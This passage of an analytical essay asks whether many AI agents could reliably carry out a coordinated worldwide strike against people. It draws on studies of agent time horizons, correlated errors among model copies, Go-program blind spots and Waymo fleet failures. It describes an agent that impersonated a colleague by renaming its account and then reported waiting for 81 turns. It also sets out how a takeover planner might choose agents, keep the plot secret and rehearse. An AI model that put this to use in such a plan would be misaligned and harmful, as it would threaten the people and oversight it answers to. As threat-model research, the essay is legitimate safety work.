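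Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting, until the run ended after 22 minutes. Restoring the agent's earlier state would not have changed the account name back.

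Actions that affect the outside world also make errors harder to repair, because an agent that goes back to a saved state may repeat an action, such as a payment. Ordinary software prevents this by recognising repeated requests, but an agent writes its request anew each time, and the new wording may not match the old.

Some failures start outside the agents. In 26 of 58 failures of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human organisations have no close equivalent to this kind of failure.

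Much of the preparation for a strike could be slow and tentative, so the agents would have time to notice a wrong plan and change it, as long as nobody outside saw the error. Once the strike began, they could reverse hardly any step. Errors made early and discovered late, as in most of these 95 runs, would therefore do the most harm.

### Are reliable agents catching up?

The 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and has grown faster since. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours near the top of the likely range. By March, she already thought such forecasts were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about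 twelve.

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

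The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the estimate dropped from 12 hours to just over 7. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November update added longer tasks.

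The figures for how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in these figures as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This could help high-reliability horizons in particular. If a model's 99% horizon is now a few minutes, a modest improvement might raise it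 to half an hour, after which progress would slow.

An operation that must not fail depends on high-reliability horizons, which seem to be growing about as fast as the 50% horizon. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher levels. Hamilton's analysis supports this, because *k* has hardly changed as models improved, so all of a model's horizons grow by about the same factor. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was a little over one hour, and Blockchain News reports 3 hours 6 minutes for the later Claude Mythos Preview.

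If the 99% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, it will stay far shorter. If it is now 1/69 as long, it needs about six doublings to reach the 50% horizon's current length, which would take 22 months at the current pace. If it is 1/1,160 as long, it needs about ten doublings, or three years. Reforming an army takes much longer than either, so if the trend continues, unreliability over long tasks may protect people for only a few years.

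Figures from inside AI companies suggest a slower pace. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style projections with data on actual use from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and from Google. One projection gives the best models in September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models, the gap falls to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

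Critics have replied that some of the requests in such data may be impossible. This objection is serious at the 80% level, because if one request in five is impossible or too vague to carry out, nobody can have an 80% horizon of any length, and the shortfall isn't evidence about the agent. There is also no human success rate on the same requests for comparison. But METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that agents do worse when a task is messy or when people judge the result as a whole. Preparing a strike would be messy in this sense, because other people would get in the way and a program could score few of the results, so METR's horizons probably overstate how reliably agents could do it.

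## If one copy fails, do they all?

A strike would need many instances, so it matters whether they fail separately or together. Copies of one model fail together far more often than chance would produce, though not always. Ten copies attempting the same problem are often worth fewer than two independent agents. Correlated failure would help a plan that needs every site to succeed, because when failures coincide, more attempts have no failures at all. It would badly hurt a plan that relies on spares, because whatever stops the first copy will probably stop its replacement too.

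### Why copies make the same mistakes

Instances of one model share the same weights (the numbers fixed in training), so they share the same blind spots, and they often receive similar instructions. Their word choice is partly random, but this affects their decisions less than one might expect. Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance", meaning that they often act alike where different people would act in many different ways.

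The experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026 contain several examples of agents acting alike. When 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared code project) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, each agent had to make something impressive on its own, and over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents in this group could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

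None of these choices is a mistake in itself, but they cause trouble when many instances make the same choice about something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

The same similarity can also let agents coordinate without making an agreement. In a pricing game, Anthropic removed every direct channel between competing sellers, but the sellers still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board.

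Copies, like people, also fail together because some problems are hard for everyone. Suppose one situation in ten is hard, and a copy fails half the time in hard situations and never in easy ones. Each copy then fails 5% of the time. If the failures were independent, two copies would both fail in 0.25% of situations (5% of 5%). Instead, they both fail in 2.5%, ten times as often, even though neither influences the other.

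Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the general rule, which Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee developed in 1985 for programs written by people:

chance that both fail = product of their average failure rates + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two agents tend to find the same situations difficult. In the example it is 2.25 percentage points. Ghanem argues that shared weights and training raise it, and also make a copy bad at inspecting another copy's work, because the model tends not to notice the kinds of flaws it tends to produce.

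*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports measurements that closely fit this account. The researchers collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions requiring a rough estimate of a quantity. Copies of a model tended to be wrong on the same questions, in the same direction and by a similar amount. Once the researchers subtracted the model's average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated, so the copies erred separately apart from the mistake they shared.

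### What are ten copies worth?

A standard formula converts a group of agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Here *N* is the number of agents and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Independent errors partly cancel in an average, so the variance of the average is 1/*N* of one agent's variance. If the errors are correlated, that fraction becomes (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*. The formula gives the number of independent agents whose average would have the same variance.

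Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured ρ for four small open models. The models chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about popular misconceptions. Errors of copies of the same model correlated at 0.68, so for ten copies

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10 / 7.12 ≈ 1.4

Adding copies hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 here. Begin and colleagues also simulated prediction markets in which copies of one model bet on the answers. The effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40. A market of ten agents got 67.6% of the answers right, while a single agent got 70.2%.

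On the estimation questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the typical error by only 1.7%.

People's mistakes are more varied than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. The errors of three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) correlated at 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions. Those models are now old and the human figure comes from other questions, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is large.

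Repeated attempts by AI agents at the same task mostly end the same way, even though an agent that works through many steps has more chances to diverge from its copies than a model that answers one question. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 147,002 attempts by coding agents to fix software problems. The correlation between outcomes on the same problem was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the model and harness.

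| Whose errors or failures | ρ | Ten are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.1–0.3 | 2.7–5.3 |
| Copies of one small model, misconceptions | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Attempts by one coding agent at the same problem | 0.71–0.82 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Copies of one model, rough estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 |

Copies of the best current models do not always fail together, though. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran each model five times on 100 programming tasks selected to be hard for such models. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five runs for only 9. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks and on all five runs for 15. On 38 tasks, a spare copy of Opus 5.5 might have succeeded where the first one fell short. On the 53 tasks where it never earned full marks, four spare copies would not have been enough.

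How much copies vary also depends on the model. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a set of scientific programming tasks, Gemini succeeded on some of its three attempts and failed on others for 33 of 85 tasks, compared with eight for Astra.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. One way to make critical software reliable is to have separate teams write the same program, run all the versions and follow the majority. This works well only if the versions seldom fail on the same input. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by having 27 programmers at two universities each write a program to make a decision from radar data. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

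In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the entry test. Of those 48 programs, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

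Many of the faulty programs had the same bug. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and they did so by calculating the circle that passes through all three. But when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages.

Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. One bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the 387, and two good programs can always outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, presumably because at least two of their members had the circle bug, so the wrong answer won the vote.

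These programs came from a mixture of models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of programs from different models with groups from a single model, using 224 problems and twelve models, most of them small or fairly old. Voting among five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. Voting among five programs from the same model achieved 24%, slightly less than with three.

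Failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem permits. Nogueira and colleagues found that this effect was strongest among programs from the same model, which suggests that copies may be especially prone to failing together in unfamiliar conditions.

### Do better models fail together more often?

Different models' errors mostly seem to become more alike as the models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

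A test of newer models supports the same conclusion. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. The errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models.

However, the three leading models were right 92% of the time on average, and the small ones 66%. At those rates, two leading models would both be wrong on about 5% of comparisons, and two small ones on about 16%. Better models therefore fail together less often, but when one fails, another is more likely to fail too.

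The trend has exceptions. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs by stronger models shared fewer failures with programs by other models. The correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors was only 0.12 on the 62 questions in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), but 0.74 in Spiro's forecasting data. How much models' failures overlap evidently depends a great deal on the task and model version.

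If a strike used copies of one model, the correlation between those copies would matter more, and there is little evidence on how that changes with capability. Begin and colleagues tested two sizes of Tulu 3. Copies of the version with 8 billion weights correlated at 0.80, and copies of the more accurate version with 70 billion correlated at 0.75. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the kind of answer people prefer, made a bigger difference. Before that stage, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.47. So this training may do more than capability to make copies alike.

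### A plan with a hundred sites

The effective number describes how much an average varies. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows that it does not by itself determine how well a majority vote will do. The outcome of a strike, which is neither an average nor a vote, depends on how many of its parts have to work.

The next table compares three cases for a plan with 100 sites and one instance at each, where every instance has a 5% chance of failing. In the first, the instances fail independently. In the second, a common failure stops all of them 4% of the time, and separate failures bring each instance's total chance of failing to 5%. In the third, if one fails, they all fail. The last column is for a single site with three instances, any one of which could do the job.

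| How the instances fail | All 100 sites succeed | At least 90 succeed | Three instances at one site all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.6% | 98.9% | 0.0125% |
| Mostly through a common failure | 34% | 96% | 4% |
| Always together | 95% | 95% | 5% |

The first figure is 0.95¹⁰⁰. In the second row, there is a 96% chance that the common failure doesn't occur. Each site then still has about a 1.04% chance of failing on its own, so the chance that none of the hundred fails is 35%. The overall chance of no failures is therefore 0.96 × 35% ≈ 34%.

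On average, five sites fail in every row. Correlation changes only whether those failures are spread over many attempts or concentrated in a few. If the plan needs every site, concentrated failures help the attackers greatly, because one failure harms the plan as much as a hundred. If the plan can lose ten sites, independent failures are slightly better for the attackers, because more than ten rarely occur at once. Independence helps far more when instances serve as spares for each other, because three identical instances are no more reliable than one, while three independent ones all fail only once in 8,000 attempts.

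The correlation between sites in the second row is about 0.79, within the range Srinivasan and colleagues found for coding agents. But the same correlation can arise in different ways, so this match doesn't show that real agents have a 34% chance. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a model in which agents share their successes as well as their failures. With probability ρ they all have the same outcome, and otherwise each succeeds or fails independently. At a correlation of 0.79, that model gives the plan a 75% chance of succeeding at all 100 sites.

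A more serious difficulty is that the measured correlations come from copies that attempted the same problem, while sites around the world would present different problems. The worst case for the attackers is that failures at different sites are nearly independent but copies at the same site still find the same things difficult, and this might well happen. Suppose the common failure now occurs separately at each site, stopping every copy there 4% of the time. With three copies at each site, the chance that all 100 sites succeed is 1.7%, hardly better than the 0.6% without spares. With three independent agents at each site, it would be 98.8%.

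Some failures would still affect every site at once, such as a false assumption in the common plan or a fault in the service that runs the model. Human subordinates with different experience might question the assumption, but copies of the planner would probably accept it.

Secrecy is another task that fails if any one instance lapses, so it helps the attackers that copies are alike. If lapses are equally common in two groups, the group whose members lapse at the same time will keep its secret more often, because its lapses fall on fewer occasions. If the attackers can run a realistic test, they can also find a shared flaw more easily beforehand, because testing one copy in effect tests them all.

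### Would different contexts or models help?

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models. But it still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

Deliberately varying the copies helps modestly. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, and the effective number rose from about 1.6 to 2.1. Making the copies' word choices much more random lowered the correlation to 0.21, but it also lowered accuracy from about 70% at ordinary settings to 62%. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, asking for unconventional solutions barely changed which inputs the programs failed on. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows mathematically that different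 prompts cannot remove an error that all the copies share.

Discussion between copies doesn't correct their shared errors either. Fortuna and Bertalanič let groups of agents debate their estimates for three rounds. The agents' disagreement shrank by 93%, but their shared error stayed the same. An AI commander that took this agreement as confirmation would become more confident without having any better reason to be.

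Using different models helps more. In the misconception questions, the correlation between different models was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by the patterns in their writing. The most different pairs had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar pairs. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a vote of only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate than a vote of all eleven, because the small models were so often wrong.

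Different models are most useful when something other than a vote can identify the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If a site immediately rejects a wrong password, three different models give the attackers three real chances to get in. But if nobody can know which method works until the strike begins, the attackers may have the right answer among their agents and still choose a wrong one. Ordinary software can supply some of the missing checks because, as Ghanem points out, a conventional testing program does not have a language model's blind spots. However, it can only look for the kinds of fault its designers anticipated.

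A planner that understood this would want similar agents across sites, if every site had to succeed, and backups that differed from one another within each site. The backups would have to include other models, perhaps from rival companies, so the planner would have to bring agents that might not share its goal into a secret plot.

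## What happens when conditions are unfamiliar and cannot be rehearsed?

Agents tend to do worse in conditions their training did not cover, and a worldwide strike would be about as unfamiliar as conditions get. Agents of 2026 do more than repeat patterns and can reason through many problems they have never seen. But reasoning doesn't supply missing facts, and nobody can rehearse a strike at full scale to collect them.

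### A forecast outside its data

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which it is used. Suppose a café owner trains a small model on ice cream sales from days between 10°C and 30°C. On those days the café sells 20 more portions for each extra degree, so the model learns this rule and forecasts well. When the temperature reaches 42°C, the model forecasts 240 more portions than on a 30°C day, but most customers stay at home and sales collapse. More tests within the original temperature range would not have revealed the error, and nothing in the model's output shows that this forecast is worse than its others.

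A good test score can hide the problem because it is an average:

failure rate = (share of familiar tasks × failure rate on them) + (share of unfamiliar tasks × failure rate on them)

Suppose an agent fails 1% of familiar tasks and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of the tasks in a test are unfamiliar, it fails about 1.5% of the tasks overall. If 80% of the tasks in an operation are unfamiliar, the same agent fails about 40% of them overall.

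No worldwide strike by AI agents has happened, so their training data contains no record of one. It does contain histories of wars and disasters, which cover parts of the problem, and a lot of fiction, in which the outcome was chosen to suit the story. A strike would also change the conditions it depends on. If it disrupted power or communications, the agents' information would quickly go out of date, and tools that had worked during preparation might fail. People would also react, perhaps in ways not seen in any earlier event.

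Much of the work would be familiar, because agents send messages, run programs and read files every day, but they would be unfamiliar with how systems and people behave when everything happens at once.

### The argument from scarce data

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay think war is a poor setting for AI because it seldom supplies the data that AI needs. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information from the available data, and judgment means deciding what is valuable. Machines can now predict well at little expense, but only with plenty of reliable data from relevant cases. Military data is sparse and often unreliable, and once AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will try to change it.

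They sort military tasks by how much data exists and how hard the judgments are:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well, as in logistics | Machines are risky, because they act on bad predictions |
| **Difficult judgments** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence | People do better, as in strategy and command |

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) conclude that relying on AI will make people more important in war, largely because people must tell the machines what to value. Agents attacking for a goal of their own wouldn't need that, so this part of the argument has little bearing on them. The part about data still applies. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect errors and counterproductive actions when goals are clear but data is sparse, and agents with a clear goal and few relevant cases would be in that position.

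Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, makes a related argument about command. He uses the American strategist John Boyd's model of decision-making, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), and puts most weight on orienting, when a commander uses experience and culture to make sense of new information. He argues that machine learning works by induction, extending patterns from past cases. People can also reason abductively, finding the best explanation for something unexpected, so they can adapt to a new situation. In a nuclear crisis, for example, an AI would have almost no real cases to learn from and would depend on simulated ones.

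Both arguments are about AI as statistical prediction. That was a fair description of most military AI when the arguments appeared, but it doesn't fit the agents of 2026. When an agent debugs an unfamiliar program, it notices an unexpected result, thinks of possible causes and tests the most likely one. Johnson claims that machines cannot reason this way, but recent agents do so throughout tasks that take a skilled person days.

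The claim about data has held up better. An agent can work out what follows from what it knows, but it cannot learn by reasoning alone whether a particular engineer will ignore an alarm or phone a colleague. When it debugs a program, it can test a guess by running the program again. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could not test their guesses so easily, and they spent days reasoning about a check that did not exist.

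People have no data about unprecedented events either, and Johnson claims only that they have "a sporting chance" of judging clearly in the chaos of war. Agents have read about far more wars and disasters than any general has, and they can work through more possible outcomes. Nobody has compared how quickly people's judgement and current agents' judgement get worse as conditions become less familiar. The scarcity of data is therefore a reason to expect friction in a strike by agents, but not clearly more friction than people would have.

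### Go programs with a blind spot

The board game Go provides unusually clear measurements of how a very strong AI can fail in positions its training seldom covered. These results are no longer recent, and they concern programs that only play Go. But those programs were far better at Go than any human, and present agents don't have that kind of lead over humans at most of their tasks.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained an attacking program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead.

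The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and repeated the training. The new attacker found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Both attackers lost to human amateurs. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

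Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had already added examples of the attack to the program's training. The researchers put another version through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. They also built a program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was at fault. They then trained new attackers against each one.

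| Defence | Defender's search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| More examples (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks that the programs had trained on. KataGo never lost to the original ring attacker after training on examples of its attack. But new attackers still beat these defences, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defender. Most of them used another version of the ring attack. Human players find the versions about equally easy to handle, but the programs had not learned how to handle the attack in general.

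More thinking helped against some attacks. The attacker that won 81% of games against an opponent using 512 search steps won only 4% when the opponent used 4,096. An agent that reasons for longer in a strange situation might also avoid some mistakes, but three of the attackers in the table still won between 42% and 78% of games against an opponent using 65,536 steps.

These attackers could also practise against a copy of their opponent for as long as they liked, which people surprised by a strike could not do. The Go results are therefore better evidence that weaknesses survive in very capable systems than of how often people would find them in time. An AI's developers, however, do have copies of it and could study its weaknesses beforehand.

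### A fleet of cars in a power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis, a fleet running similar software, are a more recent case from the physical world. They show how a well-tested system can fail when many copies meet the same unusual event, though they are not general agents that might plan a strike.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and the company eventually suspended service. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

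Waymo had prepared for traffic lights to fail. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it's safe to proceed. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them.

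A made-up example shows why the smaller power cuts gave so little warning. Suppose the staff can answer 30 requests a minute. At 20 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. If requests double to 40 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute, so after an hour there are 600 cars in it and the last one will wait 20 minutes. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car, so the real limit isn't public.

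The event had other effects that a test of a single car would have missed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and points to the danger of cars losing contact with remote staff. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

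Johnson takes a general account of accidents like this from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody foresees, so people on the spot need the freedom to respond. In a tightly coupled system, one failure spreads quickly, so someone at the centre needs to act fast. A system with both properties needs both kinds of control, and they conflict. A simultaneous worldwide strike would have both properties. If each instance checked with a coordinator before doing anything unusual, the checks could pile up just when everything was unusual. If instances decided for themselves, the coordinator could not stop a bad decision in time.

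### The same mistake after a repair

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones on freeways. The Washington Times (2026) reports one such case in the Phoenix area on 11 April, five on 19 April, and seven cars that drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The recall report gave two possible causes: the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or it had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, said in its notice *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) that Waymo was still developing the remedy. Waymo restricted freeway driving in the meantime.

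Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson says these incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions in response to the May cases.

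Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets and issued two more recalls. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that one recall concerned closed freeway lanes and the other manual traffic control. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

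This looks like what happened with the Go programs, which learned to handle known attacks but not variations on them. The comparison is uncertain because the public accounts don't give the number of closures the cars handled correctly before and after the repair. The repair may have prevented most errors but left a few.

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. The company reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It also reports 86% fewer injury-causing crashes involving cyclists (Waymo, 2026). Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautioned that the cars and software change constantly, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier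 versions. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the recent freeway incidents.

Waymo can have both this record and these failures because almost all of those miles were ordinary driving. The average is the right measure for a taxi service, and Waymo's is much better than that of human drivers. A strike would consist largely of the rare conditions that barely affect such an average. Another difference is that Waymo could pause its service, send people to retrieve the cars and try again months later.

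### What could agents rehearse?

Agents could rehearse a great deal in simulation. They could run the same plan thousands of times, find faults in their software, practise passing messages and test responses to many kinds of setback. Records of real power cuts and computer failures would help make the simulation realistic. Clausewitz valued peacetime exercises because they make difficulties half familiar, and agents can run far more exercises than an army can.

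But a simulation only shows what follows from the assumptions its designers put into it. Suppose a plan succeeds in all *n* of its rehearsals. By a standard rule of statistics, one can then be 95% confident that its failure rate under the simulated conditions is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 successful rehearsals, that limit is 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the simulation leaves out something important, and that the plan would then fail half the time. Its overall chance of failure is

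0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

Another million rehearsals would hardly change this figure, because nearly all the risk comes from what the simulation leaves out.

People's reactions are especially hard to simulate. If agents used copies of their own model to play the people, the copies would react as the model expects people to react, so the agents wouldn't notice if those expectations were wrong. Tseng and colleagues suspect that something similar caused KataGo's blind spot, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions where it is weak. Using different models to play the people would help somewhat, as would comparing the simulation's forecasts with how people behaved in past emergencies.

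An agent may also be unable to tell a real situation from a test its developers set up. It might pass up a real opportunity because it suspects a test, or reveal its intentions by acting in a test it believes is real.

### Only one real attempt

Yudkowsky argues that every test before the "first critical try" at making a dangerous AI safe involves an AI that cannot yet overpower people, while the real case involves one that can. If some problems appear only in the real case, no earlier test will reveal them. Engineers normally learn about such problems from early failures and then fix them, but here the first failure would leave no chance to try again.

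The same reasoning applies to AI agents that get one attempt at a strike. All their rehearsals would take place in a world where no strike was happening. Waymo's checks had worked in real power cuts, which are a better test than any simulation, and they still failed in a larger one. The agents could not learn from smaller strikes without revealing themselves.

This does not prove that a first attempt must fail. The unknown problems might be minor, and people would also be facing an unprecedented event, without having planned for it. A capable planner could also rely on familiar actions wherever possible and allow for more failures than it expected. But for a first attempt, its estimate of how many more to allow for would come largely from the same simulations. If they predicted that five sites in a hundred would fail, a plan that could tolerate ten failures would look safe, but it would not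 work if fifteen sites failed.

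## Can many instances with one goal work together reliably?

Instances with one goal work together well when each can do its part alone, but much less well when the parts depend on each other. Newer models coordinate better, but they still lose information that a single agent would have used. Setting a time in advance would let the instances strike together, but it would not help them correct the strike or call it off at a late stage.

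### Why a shared goal is not enough

Suppose a hundred instances have to be ready by Friday, and on Wednesday one of them learns that a tool they all rely on will stop working on Thursday. It has to judge whether the others already know and whether another instance is telling them. If it wrongly assumes that another instance is, nobody gets the warning. If every instance that notices the problem warns all the others, each receives dozens of copies of the same message, which take up room in its limited context. The instances can make either mistake even if they agree on the goal.

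Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, give a simple formula for the difficulty of bringing scattered facts together. Each of *N* agents holds one fact, and *q* is the chance that a given fact gets through to a coordinator, which means that its holder sends it and the coordinator reads it and records it correctly. If the coordinator is one of the agents and the transfers are independent,

chance that the coordinator has every fact = *q*^(*N* − 1)

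With a hundred agents and *q* at 99%, the coordinator has every fact 37% of the time. Letting any agent act as coordinator multiplies the chance of success by at most *N*, the number of agents, which helps little when *q* is low. At 90%, the chance that at least one of the hundred has every fact is no more than 0.3%. Agents can ask again for a missing report if they notice it is missing. But the number of messages also grows quickly as agents are added. If every agent sends one message to each of the others, four agents receive 12 messages in total and a hundred receive 9,900.

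People coordinate partly by meeting before they start. Anthropic points out that human organisations may spend a lot of time agreeing on a direction, whereas for agents, passing on context takes about as much work as acting on it. Redoing a job may therefore take an agent about as much work as asking who has already done it.

### Working side by side and working together

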